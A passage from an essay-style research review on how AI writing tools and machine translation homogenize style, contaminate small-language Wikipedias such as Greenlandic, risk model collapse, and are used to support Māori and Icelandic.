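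These figures mostly describe the drafts, which supplied over 85% of the words in the finished emails on average. The researchers had also picked the drafts that contrasted most in style, so everyday drafts would probably change emails less. They analysed only people who asked for both drafts, which 97% of the Japanese but only 64% of the Americans did. Some of those who refused said that writing for themselves felt more genuine.

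People therefore seem willing to accept a draft's style in either direction, so the style the model offers matters a lot. All three models wrote more indirectly when the researchers prompted them in Japanese than in English. A Japanese employee who asks for help in Japanese will tend to get something closer to Japanese norms, but one who switches to English because the assistant works better in it may lose some of that style.

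### What rewriting removes

People also ask AI to polish texts they have already written. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, collected more than 880,000 texts and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite about 10,000 of them. They scored each text's complexity by the variety of its words and the structure of its sentences. After rewriting, the scores varied 21% to 50% less from text to text. There were exceptions, such as a rise in variation of about 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of research abstracts, though this may have been chance.

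The researchers also trained classifiers to infer facts about authors from their texts, then ran the same classifiers on the rewritten versions. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

| Author's characteristic | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
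| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |

Rewriting hid authors' ages almost completely and weakened the other signals. Some of the drop may have occurred because the classifiers were trained only on human originals and could have missed cues in the rewrites. When they misclassified the author of a rewritten text, they more often predicted someone older, male or a Democrat.

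A few of the cues that Sourati and colleagues list as having disappeared barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use went from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to make it statistically insignificant. The difference between men and women in their use of negative-emotion words shrank much more, by nearly two thirds. Neurotic people still used more negative-emotion words, and people who cared about moral purity still used more religious words.

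More recent models have much the same effect. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style. For each feature, all three models shifted the stories in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while words became longer and commas more frequent. The narrators also gave fewer explicit reasons and reflected more on what they had learned. Software that compared writing styles could match 14% of GPT-5.4's rewrites to their originals, but only 1% to 2% of the other models'. No people took part, so the results don't show how many of these changes a writer would have accepted.

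Whether rewriting preserves meaning is less clear. Sourati and colleagues conclude that it does, because 87% of their rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original. But such a score can stay high even when a sentence's meaning is reversed. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America wasn't ready for the cars.

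Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write essays on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini. Neutral answers were nearly 70% more common among people who relied heavily on the model. But participants decided how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

### Changes in published writing

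If many people use AI in this way, published writing should be getting more uniform. Sourati and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, variation in complexity fell in Reddit stories, local American news and computer science abstracts. But in the abstracts it had been falling since at least 2018, and in the news it didn't follow the estimated level of AI use. The Reddit stories fit the AI explanation best. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), which replots the data, shows that their variation dropped sharply only after the release.

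Software may have begun to homogenize research papers before chatbots existed. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to infer authors' native language from the English abstracts of papers on language technology. The more accurate classifier was right for 72.8% of papers from 2015 or earlier and 63.3% of those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline had already appeared in papers from 2016 to 2022, and the further drop after that was not statistically significant. Utami and Sasano point to neural machine translation, which Google introduced in 2016, but the timing alone doesn't prove it was the cause.

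The broadest study is by Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, and uses news writing. To find the words that AI overuses in each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences from news sites in 2020 and 2021, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first half of each, and compared its endings with the journalists' own. The score for each word is

log[(m + 0.5) / (h + 0.5)],

where m is the number of the model's endings that contain the word and h is the number of human ones. Adding 0.5 avoids dividing by zero. For "emphasize" the counts were 5,180 and 16, which gives log(314) ≈ 5.75. Verbs with this meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

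Juzek then compared how often news sites used each language's 20 highest-scoring words in 2020–2021 and in 2023–2024. Use rose by 15.1% on average, increasing in 26 languages and falling in eight. News vocabulary changes for many reasons, so Juzek also tracked 20 words per language that the model and the journalists had used about equally often. Use of these fell by 4.5% on average. In ten languages with records back to 2012, use of words for a few ideas that appeared unusually often in the model's text was fairly steady before rising considerably after 2022.

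These comparisons make it unlikely that words typical of AI text rose only because news vocabulary in general was changing. The rise could still reflect a change in which websites the collection covers, which Juzek had no way of checking. The results also range from an 89% rise in Romanian to a 33% fall in Persian, so something besides AI probably affected them. Even if 20 words become more common in a language, the language can remain as varied as before. Juzek does not claim that the 34 languages are becoming more alike overall.

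### Speech and writing without AI

Word counts from news sites can't show whether journalists wrote with AI or picked up its vocabulary from reading AI text. Unscripted speech is a better test because people rarely use a chatbot while speaking. Juzek cites Yakura and colleagues (2024) and Anderson and colleagues (2025), who found that words that AI uses unusually often became more common in spoken English, including unscripted speech, after ChatGPT's release. This is the best evidence so far that AI affects people's unaided language. But a trend across many speakers doesn't show that the people whose speech changed had used AI, or that AI caused the change.

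The experiments on writing didn't test whether using AI has a lasting effect on how people write. Agarwal and colleagues never asked people to write alone after using suggestions, and Sakai and colleagues had participants write their unaided email first. In those unaided emails, Japanese and American employees still wrote quite differently more than three years after ChatGPT's release, though there is no earlier measurement to compare this with. A direct test would have people write alone before they started using an assistant and again some months later.

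Some people may also avoid words they associate with AI. Juzek notes that a few conspicuous AI words may have become less common once people noticed them, while others kept becoming more common. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, studies this avoidance as another way AI could change language.

### Ways of keeping variety

Individual texts can become more varied while the collection they belong to becomes less so. With AI, the Indian participants used a wider range of words in each essay, which brought them level with the Americans. In the rewritten stories that van Nuenen studied, one measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 53%, even as the stories grew more alike. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found that access to a model's ideas improved people's individual stories but made them more similar to one another. A writer may be happy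 with the result, but later models learn from all the stories together.

When van Nuenen told the models to preserve the author's voice, the average change in style was 32% smaller. The models stopped removing contractions, but the instruction had little effect on the loss of first-person pronouns.

Personalization might do more, since drafts in the writer's own cultural style hardly changed how indirect the emails were. But a draft that suits a country doesn't preserve the differences between individuals within it. Sakai and colleagues gave everyone who wrote the same kind of email the same draft. The Japanese participants took about 90% of their words from the indirect draft, so their emails kept a Japanese style but must have been very similar to each other. Agarwal and colleagues suggest letting people upload writing samples so that an assistant can imitate each person's style, but neither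 team tested this.

Any such system would also have to overcome people's tendency to accept the software's suggestions. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, one participant described suggestions as "more like a default". Other participants noticed that the suggestions were slanted and rejected them.

### Style, content and values

Most of this research measures style, and none of it tests whether using AI changes a person's values.

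| Study | Style | Content or viewpoint | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Similarity, signs of nationality, vocabulary | Foods, festivals and public figures | Surveyed only to compare the two countries |
| Sakai and colleagues | Indirectness and politeness | Not measured | Not measured |
| Sourati and colleagues | Variation in complexity, signs of identity | Similarity of meaning | Signs of authors' moral values in their texts |
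| van Nuenen | 13 features of wording | Similarity of meaning | Not measured |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Wording and tone | Position taken in essays | Not measured |
| Utami and Sasano | Signs of native language | Not measured | Not measured |
| Juzek | Frequency of particular words | Not measured | Not measured |

Agarwal and colleagues used a questionnaire on ten values, such as tradition and conformity, only to confirm that their Indian and American participants came from different cultures. The two groups differed on eight of the ten. Participants answered it after writing, so the researchers could have checked whether those who had used AI gave different answers, but they report no such comparison. They do cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people who wrote with a model that favored one view moved toward that view, though an opinion on one subject can change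 much more easily than a person's values.

AI could also weaken the signs of people's values in their writing without changing the values themselves. When predicting moral values, the classifiers that Sourati and colleagues trained beat guessing by 0.119 with the original texts but by only 0.057, about half as much, with the rewritten ones, even though the writers' values were the same. A model trained on the rewritten texts would have less evidence of those values to learn from, although the values it expressed would also depend on its post-training.

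## Greenlandic and other small Wikipedias filled with machine text

In a language with little writing online, a few people with a machine translator can produce much of the text used to train later models, whereas English has so many writers that AI suggestions can change its body of text only gradually. The best-documented cases come from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and developers routinely include in training data.

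### How the Greenlandic edition closed

Greenlandic, the official language of Greenland, has roughly 60,000 speakers, but hardly any of them wrote for its Wikipedia. Jacob Judah reported on the edition in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, September 2025). Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic in Copenhagen, took over as administrator in about 2021, when the edition was nearly twenty years old and had some 1,500 articles. He found that people who didn't speak the language had written almost all of them. A growing number of these contributors seemed to be pasting in text from machine translators, which they couldn't check. The articles contained basic grammatical mistakes, meaningless words and random strings of letters, and one gave Canada a population of 41. Wehr deleted nearly everything because he thought the edition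 could survive only if it started again.

On 12 September 2025, the Language Committee of Wikimedia, the movement that runs Wikipedia, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee explains that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades and that the edition had barely grown in five years. Most articles were short or unintelligible. The nonsense text came first from experimental machine translators for Greenlandic and later from tools such as Google Translate, and a single active administrator had to find and delete it. The committee also mentions a seemingly negative attitude to the project in Greenland. It moved the remaining articles to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions.

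AI made this edition worse, but the shortage of Greenlandic writers came first. Wehr's mass deletion took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and better translators would not have given the edition a community. Wikipedia counted 361 editions in March 2026, of which only 16 had closed. A language can also move from the Incubator to a full edition. Nawat, which people speak mainly in El Salvador, spent 16 years there, many of them dormant, until volunteers revived the project with technical training and a campaign for contributors. Wikimedia recognized it as a full edition in January 2026, according to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026).

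### How much machine text other editions contain

Volunteers working on Wikipedias in four African languages told Judah that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. These figures are estimates by people who know the editions well, not counts from a random sample. MIT Technology Review audited the Wikipedia in Inuktitut, a Canadian Arctic language closely related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated portions.

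The two estimates measure different things, so they can't show which edition is worse off. A long Inuktitut page with one translated paragraph counts toward the two thirds, while the African figures refer to whole articles that nobody corrected. Neither gives the machine-written share of all words, which would matter most for training.

Machine translation can add errors to Wikipedia even when the people behind it mean well. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays translators a monthly stipend to expand Wikipedia and uses language models for most of the work. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes how the models introduced errors into the articles and how Wikipedia's editors responded by restricting this kind of translation. The editors could respond because they had noticed the errors, but almost nobody on the Greenlandic edition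 was in a position to notice such errors.

The Scots Wikipedia was damaged without any AI. Scots is a close relative of English, and about 1.5 million people in Scotland said in the 2011 census that they could speak it. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't know the language had written a huge part of its Wikipedia. By one count they had created nearly 23,000 articles, about a third of the edition. In *The Scots Wikipedia page scandal highlights AI’s data problem*, Rivero (2020) described the result as "English with a put-on Scottish accent". Volunteers reviewed the edition and deleted many of the articles. It shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021, and to 34,000 by November 2026.

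Having many speakers therefore isn't enough to protect an edition, since Scots has about 25 times as many as Greenlandic. An edition also needs people who will read its articles critically and correct them. The teenager needed unusual persistence to write thousands of articles by hand, but machine translation lets anyone produce as many in an afternoon. Machine text in Greenlandic can also be harder for outsiders to recognize than the odd Scots that many English speakers could spot, because someone who knows no Greenlandic can't tell a real word from an invented one.

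### What reaches the models

A few thousand bad articles would be a tiny share of the English text on the web, but Wikipedia can be a large part of all the text available in a small language. Judah cites a 2020 estimate that Wikipedia supplied more than half the training data for systems that translate some African languages, including Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. In a 2022 study, German researchers found that it was the only easily accessible online source for 27 languages.

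Irish has more text than most of these languages, but still very little. Kevin Scannell, who works on Irish-language technology, estimates in a set of slides that everything ever written in Irish comes to less than a billion words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, more than ten thousand times as much. Scannell describes the Irish in standard training collections as poor, partly because machine translation has heavily polluted the web crawls that supply it.

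Judah describes a loop in which bad translations enter Wikipedia, models learn from them, and people use the models to write more bad articles. Each step is plausible, but no one has traced the same errors through the whole loop. Developers seldom reveal which pages they trained on, and some filter out suspicious text or give it less weight. Greenland's newspapers, broadcaster and government also publish in Greenlandic, so a developer who wanted better text could find some. But deleting an article doesn't remove it from copies of Wikipedia people downloaded earlier.

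No one seems to have measured how much these articles have harmed a model. The harm is particularly hard to measure in Greenlandic, because researchers have had few tests for the language. *A New Benchmark for Kalaallisut-Danish Neural Machine Translation* (Kristensen-McLachlan and Nedergård, 2024) presented one partly to fill that gap. For Scots, researchers could train one small model on a copy of the Scots Wikipedia from early 2020, and another on the same amount of text from a copy made after the clean-up. If Scots speakers who didn't know which model was which rated the second model's writing higher, the difference in ratings would be a direct estimate of the damage.

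### Model collapse, step by step

Machine text that was wrong from the start contaminates training data. Even correct machine text could harm later models through model collapse, in which models gradually lose rare forms and later produce worse text overall.

A collection of human text contains only some of the words and constructions that people use, and it is most likely to lack the rare ones. A model trained on it learns the common forms well and the rare ones badly or not at all, so its output uses the common forms slightly too often. If people publish that output and the next model is trained on it, the next model starts with less variety than the first, and its own output has even less. The early losses are hard to see because the text remains fluent. If the process continues long enough, the output can become repetitive or incoherent.

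Small collections lose more at the first step. Suppose that a grammatical form occurs in 0.1% of a language's sentences. The probability that a random sample of 1,000 sentences doesn't contain it is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

If a form appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, the probability that a random sample of 10,000 sentences lacks it is 0.999^10000 ≈ 0.000045, or about one in 22,000. If a language has 200 forms this rare, a random sample of 1,000 sentences will lack about 74 of them, and the larger sample will almost certainly contain them all.

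To see the effect of repeated training, suppose a model copies the frequencies in its training text exactly, never produces a form it hasn't seen, and has its output completely replace the old text. The table gives the approximate chance that the form has vanished by each generation of text, counting the human-written text as the first.

| Generation of text | 1,000 sentences per generation | 10,000 sentences per generation |
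|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 63% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

The model in this example isn't biased toward common forms. Rare forms disappear only because their counts vary by chance, and a form that reaches zero can't return. A larger collection delays the loss but doesn't prevent it.

Unlike this model, real models can combine parts of words and sentences they have seen into correct forms they haven't, which helps preserve variety. That ability matters for Greenlandic, where a single word can express as much as an English sentence, so fluent writers constantly produce words that appear nowhere else. But real models also tend to choose likely wording, which removes rare forms faster than chance would.

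### Loss of variety within a language

*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2026) is mainly about that preference. The "tail" is the long list of words and constructions that people rarely use. Vanmassenhove argues that language models reduce this variety within languages, including healthy ones, whereas people tend to reshape it.

Human learners also simplify language. In experiments on iterated learning, one person learns an invented language from another's imperfect examples and passes it on to the next, and the language becomes more regular over several rounds. But regular parts can also be combined to express new things. People keep adding words too, and one study of digitized books estimated that English vocabulary grew by more than 70% in fifty years. They do this partly to name new things and to sound different from their neighbours, reasons that don't apply to a model.

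The most concrete evidence comes from Vanmassenhove's earlier work on machine translation. English "president" can be *président* or *présidente* in French, and the systems chose the masculine form more often than the data's existing bias would explain. In systems trained on translated text, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared altogether. This shows why rarity is a poor guide to value. Groups of women presidents are uncommon, but French has no other correct form of the word for them.

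Vanmassenhove describes more recent experiments by Kouwenhoven and colleagues in which people and language models developed artificial languages. The languages that models developed with each other were less varied than those that people developed, but the difference shrank when a model worked with a person. Most small-language Wikipedias would fall between these conditions, depending on how much of the text the person pasting it in can correct.

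Tests that compare one human text with one machine text can miss the loss because it appears only across many texts. For example, the rewritten stories grew more alike even though each used a wider vocabulary. Vanmassenhove also argues that standard translation scores aren't designed to detect the loss, since they measure each translation separately.

The paper bases its argument on a selection of studies, mostly of languages with plenty of data. Vanmassenhove acknowledges that future systems might avoid some of these effects, and that engineers could see standardization as a gain in efficiency. Some apparent errors are also hard to attribute to machines. For example, models invent Irish words by giving English words Irish spelling, but Irish speakers often do the same.

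### Why small languages might collapse first

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, accept that model collapse may never become serious for English, but argue that it would first reach communities with little data, money or computing power. In a model that learns many languages at once, most of a small language's sentences are already in the tail of the training distribution.

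The share of machine text could also rise faster in small languages. Jarvis and colleagues expect the amount of human writing online to depend on a community's resources, while the amount of machine writing, which is cheap, may depend more on its population. Suppose one language has 10 million speakers and 10 million human-written pages, and another has a million speakers but only 100,000 pages. If each speaker publishes one machine-written page, machines will have written half the pages in the first language and 91% in the second. They also consider the opposite case, in which machine text grows in proportion to the text each language already has online. The share of machine text would then be about the same in every language, and large languages might even be harmed more at first.

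They also argue that synthetic text increases the amount of data a system needs to improve. In a simplified mathematical model that they take from Dohmatob and colleagues, cutting a system's error to a tenth requires ten times as much human data, an increase from 1,000 examples to 10,000. If 10% of the data is synthetic, it requires 100,000. These figures depend on an assumed quality for the synthetic data, so they are not a forecast for any real language. But if each additional page helps less, a community that can't afford to produce more human text is least able to make up the difference.

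Publishing machine text may degrade the little data these communities have, but if they publish none, their language's share of the web falls as others publish more. Jarvis and colleagues think adding synthetic text may be better than letting that share shrink further, so they are less opposed to machine text than their paper's title suggests.

The experiment by Jarvis and colleagues does little to support their case. They measured how well GPT-2, an English-centred model from 2019, predicted sentences in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. It predicted English and French better than Indonesian and Albanian. When they mixed in sentences that GPT-2 had generated, the scores for the different languages moved closer together. But a model usually predicts its own output well, so adding that output would improve the scores even if no language had lost anything. Swedish and Polish changed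 most, although neither is short of text. The paper also gives inconsistent sample sizes, with 5,000 generated sentences per language in one place and 2,000 in another. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary. A proper test would retrain a multilingual model several times and check which words and constructions it could still use in each language.

### Keeping the human text

The table above depends on developers replacing all the old text at every generation. They have no reason to do this, since they can keep their human text and add machine text to it. In a 2025 position paper that Jarvis and colleagues discuss at length, Schaeffer and colleagues criticize alarming predictions for relying on the assumption that old text is replaced.

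Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed how much difference this makes. In a simple statistical model, error grows without limit if each generation's data replaces the last, but stays below a fixed ceiling if the data accumulate. The rare grammatical form shows why. Suppose each generation adds a batch of machine text as large as the original human collection. The first batch makes up half of the total, the next a third, then a quarter, so each has less power to change the form's overall frequency. The variance that the batches add, as a fraction of the variance in the original human sample, is at most

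1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + … ≈ 0.645.

All the later generations together therefore add less random error than the human sample already had. The form also can't vanish from the collection, because the human sentences containing it remain.

This reply is strong for English but weaker for small languages. Keeping the human text can't restore forms that a small collection missed. The calculation also assumes that machine errors are random. Suppose that a model always produces a rare form 10% less often than its training text does. After ten generations with replacement, the form would have about 35% of its original frequency. With accumulation it would still have about 81%, but it would keep falling slowly. The machine batches may also be larger than the human collection. At the highest of the African estimates, 60% of an edition's articles are machine translations, or three for every two other articles.

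If most contributors to a small-language Wikipedia use the same machine translator, they will publish the same mistakes thousands of times, and a model trained on that text could learn them as normal usage. Jarvis and colleagues consider the possibility that errors cancel out, because there are many ways of being wrong and no single one should dominate. That reasoning fits poorly when most of the errors come from one translator.

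### Filtering and useful synthetic data

Developers can also choose which machine text to keep. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that selecting a model's better outputs with a verifier can prevent the decline, even if the verifier is imperfect. They tested this on a mathematical problem and on news summaries, where there are good ways to check the output, but Greenlandic has fewer. *M-GATE* found that current models often accept ungrammatical sentences even in Finnish, so for many small languages the verifier would have to be a fluent speaker with time to check the text.

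A poor filter can remove the wrong text. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a widely used web collection whose makers discarded every page containing any of about 400 offensive words, including pages by people who were reclaiming some of those words. A detector of machine text could similarly misclassify a dialect or unusual spelling that was rare in its training data, and so discard the human writing that a small language most needs.

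Synthetic data can still improve models for languages with little text. The best-established method is back-translation, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch introduced in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2016). To train a Turkish-to-English system, they machine-translated ordinary English sentences into Turkish and added the pairs to the training data. Scores on a task with little Turkish data rose by 2.1 to 3.4 points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

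Back-translation works because the machine text is used only as input. The system reads clumsy machine Turkish and learns to produce the English that a person wrote, so mistakes in the Turkish do limited harm. To translate into Greenlandic this way, developers would start with sentences by Greenlandic writers and machine-translate them into the other language. The articles that Wehr deleted instead presented the machine's Greenlandic as the text to imitate, and developers had no sign that it wasn't written by a Greenlander.

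## Māori, Icelandic and machine translation as evidence that AI can slow shift

The people who pasted machine text into the Greenlandic Wikipedia couldn't judge what they were publishing, but fluent Māori speakers in the far north of New Zealand check a machine's output themselves. Their speech recogniser is probably the best-known example of AI being used to support a small language. Tools like it could let people use their own language for tasks that now require a dominant one. Good translation might even reduce people's need to learn the dominant language. If either happened widely, AI would slow language shift.

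### A Māori radio station's speech recogniser

Te reo Māori, the Māori language, declined fastest between 1900 and 1950. WHYY's *How some endangered language speakers get creative with AI for preservation efforts* traces the pressure on the language to an 1867 law under which schools barred children from speaking it. Māori people have worked to revive it since the 1970s. Te Hiku Media, a charity that belongs to five Far North tribes, began broadcasting in 1990 and kept its recordings.

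According to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, the station had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers by 2017, but transcribing them was slow and expensive. To train software to do it, the team needed recordings whose exact words it already knew. Staff first invited elders to the station to read phrases aloud. These were the voices they most wanted, but there were far too few recordings, so they launched a public campaign called Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori"). In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The campaign produced about 300 hours of speech. In *Indigenous ASR*, Mahelona and Jones (2020), two of the station's staff, describe using it to build the first Māori speech recogniser.

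Engineers usually judge a recogniser by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken.

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's error rate fell from 27% to 10% as its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. The team also changed the model's design, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra data. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) gives an accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech. The lower figure may be the better guide to everyday conversation, because bilingual people often mix their languages.

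An error rate doesn't show which words a system gets wrong. At one point Te Hiku's recogniser tended to lose text when a second person started speaking. The engineers trained a new version that fixed much of this and had a lower error rate, but it mishandled the local dialect. Native speakers in the Far North often pronounce *wh* as *h*, saying *hakarongo* for *whakarongo* ("to listen"), though the spelling stays the same. Earlier versions spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

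The team suspected, but did not test, that the problem came from the 930 hours of English it had added to the training data, since English words like "happy" teach a model to write the sound as *h*. It fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the languages. Te Hiku's language specialists, who can hold back a release, had held back the flawed version despite its better score. If the team is right about the cause, data from a dominant language had begun to erase a feature of a minority dialect, and it took fluent speakers to notice.

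### Who controls the recordings

Te Hiku uses the recogniser to transcribe its archive and offers it to others through a transcription site, Kaituhi. It has also released Rongo, an app for practising Māori pronunciation. The archive could also matter for training data, because it holds a large amount of language not produced by a model, for a language with little written text. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says Te Hiku had 3,500 hours of native speakers' audio when it developed its first systems. At 150 words a minute, that would be about 30 million words, though songs and pauses would lower the figure.

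Other developers might not be allowed to train on this data. Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* is named after the Māori word for guardianship. People who submit recordings to Kaituhi remain guardians of those recordings and decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the service. Te Hiku has promised to use the speech it collected from the public only for the benefit of Māori people. In 2024, Radio New Zealand agreed to share old broadcasts for developing Māori language tools, on terms that ruled out making money from access to the broadcasts or reusing them in ways the parties hadn't agreed, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024).

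In a newer project, Keegan, a researcher working on a synthetic Māori voice, has gone further by deciding not to release it publicly. He is discussing guardianship with the three tribes to which the speaker, Katipa, belongs. A Wellington company donated the hosting and computing power for the first year, but keeping control after that will mean finding someone to pay for computers.

Control can also leave general chatbots worse at Māori. If the best Māori text stays out of public collections, companies will train on whatever else they find, and many Māori people will use those companies' products anyway. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, gave a popular translation tool a Māori sentence meaning "Men and women hold on to the land". It returned "white man, white woman, keep the land". Withholding good data won't correct such mistakes, but releasing it might not either, and a community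 can't easily take its recordings back once a company has trained on them. Licensing selected text to a developer, with Māori speakers testing the result, might be a reasonable compromise.

### English in Icelandic children's lives

Icelandic is in a much stronger position than Māori. Iceland has only about 400,000 people, but Icelandic is the language of its schools and government, and people have written it since at least the twelfth century. The worry is what children do on screens. The Government of Iceland's *The Icelandic Approach* lists English-language games and media among the threats, along with tourism, a growing number of residents who don't speak Icelandic, and interactive technology that works mainly in English.

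Between 2016 and 2019, Sigríður Sigurjónsdóttir and Eiríkur Rögnvaldsson led a project that measured Icelanders' exposure to English and examined whether it affected their Icelandic. The team sent an online survey to 5,000 randomly selected people aged 3 to 98 and then interviewed 240 of those who answered. *Digital language contact with English* (Sigurjónsdóttir, 2023) summarises the results for children aged 3 to 12. The survey covered 724 of them, and the team gave language tests to 106, chosen to include children with little, average and heavy exposure to English.

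On a typical day the tested children spent about 90 minutes hearing, reading or using English and 519 minutes on Icelandic. English made up 14% of the total on average, ranging from none to 52% for individual children. Older children got more English than younger ones but about the same amount of Icelandic, which suggests that English was mostly adding to their Icelandic rather than replacing it. However, this comparison is between children of different ages, not the same children as they grew.

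The effects on their Icelandic were small. In the survey, children who used smart devices more had slightly weaker Icelandic vocabularies. In the tests, English exposure had no detectable effect on Icelandic vocabulary, but children who were exposed to more English used the standard subjunctive less and spoke in shorter utterances. The researchers tested many features of Icelandic, so one or two of these links could be due to chance. Exposure had a much clearer benefit for children's English. In its *Final report* (2020), the project concluded that the status of Icelandic "is still strong".

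Other findings are less reassuring. Teenagers and young adults viewed Icelandic more negatively than older people did. Many children associated það with schoolwork and correct grammar, and English with entertainment, travel and technology. This resembles what happened in Gapun, where the new language gained prestige before children stopped speaking the old one. Among 10- to 12-year-olds, 29% agreed that they used English when playing with friends. One study within the project indicated that children who speak Icelandic at home and children who learned it as a second language prefer to talk to each other in English.

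That last finding matters more for language shift than the hours children spend on games, because it concerns conversation between people. First-generation immigrants made up 15.5% of Iceland's population at the start of 2021. If their children speak English with classmates and continue as adults, English could become an ordinary language of friendship and marriage in Iceland, even if Icelandic parents still speak Icelandic at home.

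The Faroe Islands, whose language is closely related to Icelandic, show that English can also displace another dominant language. Danish was the language of Faroese schools and churches until the late 1930s. In a 2019 survey of 32 people, those aged 20 to 40 spoke more English each day than Danish, while older people still spoke more Danish, and everyone spoke mostly Faroese. The sample is tiny, but the pattern fits Curaçao and Aruba, where using English with chatbots may be displacing Dutch more than Papiamentu/o. Iceland has no other dominant language for English to displace, so when Icelanders speak more English, they mostly do it in place of Icelandic.

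All of these figures predate ChatGPT. They show that several years of smartphones and English-language games had done little measurable harm to children's Icelandic. They can't show what a talking assistant would do, because the English in children's games and videos was only partly interactive. But they provide a baseline, which hardly any other small language has.

### Iceland's work with AI companies

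The Icelandic government has tried to make new technology work in Icelandic. It worked with OpenAI on GPT-4 and adopted a further *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024). According to 3L3C's *AI Language Preservation*, a company blog, earlier models gave confident wrong answers to questions such as what Donald Duck is called in Icelandic. GPT-4 did better, but it still made grammatical mistakes and wrote sentences that followed English patterns. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the performance gap has since narrowed for many languages.

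In November 2025 Iceland announced a pilot with Anthropic that gives teachers access to the company's AI, training and technical support. Euronews (2025) reported that the system supports Icelandic but that the government had not disclosed the pilot's length or cost. The pilot is designed around teachers' needs, so it could succeed by saving them time without changing how much Icelandic their pupils speak or read.

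In September 2026 Iceland's education minister presented the latest results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, which indicated that only 56% of Icelandic pupils had basic reading skills. In *Að PISA upp í vindinn*, published in the newspaper Vísir, Steingrímsson (2026) asked whether AI could translate teaching material for children. Jónsson (2026), in *Komi til greina að nýta gervigreind í námsgagnagerð*, reported that a month later the minister, Inga Sæland, was open to using AI to produce such material, and that she put the government's eventual contribution to new material at almost 700 million krónur. More books in Icelandic would give children more reasons to read it. But if machines translate many of them, pupils will learn written Icelandic partly from machine text, and editors will need to catch sentences that follow English phrasing.

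In October 2026 a group appointed by the Icelandic government made 69 proposals for AI in areas including schools, language technology and copyright. The government has approved a cross-ministry steering group and plans to update its action plan on AI and language technology by the end of the year, according to *Iceland's AI Plan Puts Language and Public Services at the Centre* (All Things Nordic, 2026). Olesen writes in *Er gervigreind til góðs eða bara á blaði?* (2026) that the quality of the proposals matters less than whether anyone gets the responsibility, money and powers to carry them out.

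Few small languages have a government that can negotiate with AI companies, as Icelandic does. Nearly all native-born children in Iceland also spoke the language when its programme began. Even if the programme succeeds, a community that has stopped speaking its language to children couldn't expect the same result from the same tools.

### When translation replaces knowing a language

People often learn a dominant language because they need it to earn a living, and parents may pass it on for the same reason. This reason would weaken if translation let a farmer sell to foreign buyers, or an engineer read foreign manuals, without learning the dominant language. In the Abrams-Strogatz model, cheap translation would reduce *s*, the status of the dominant language.

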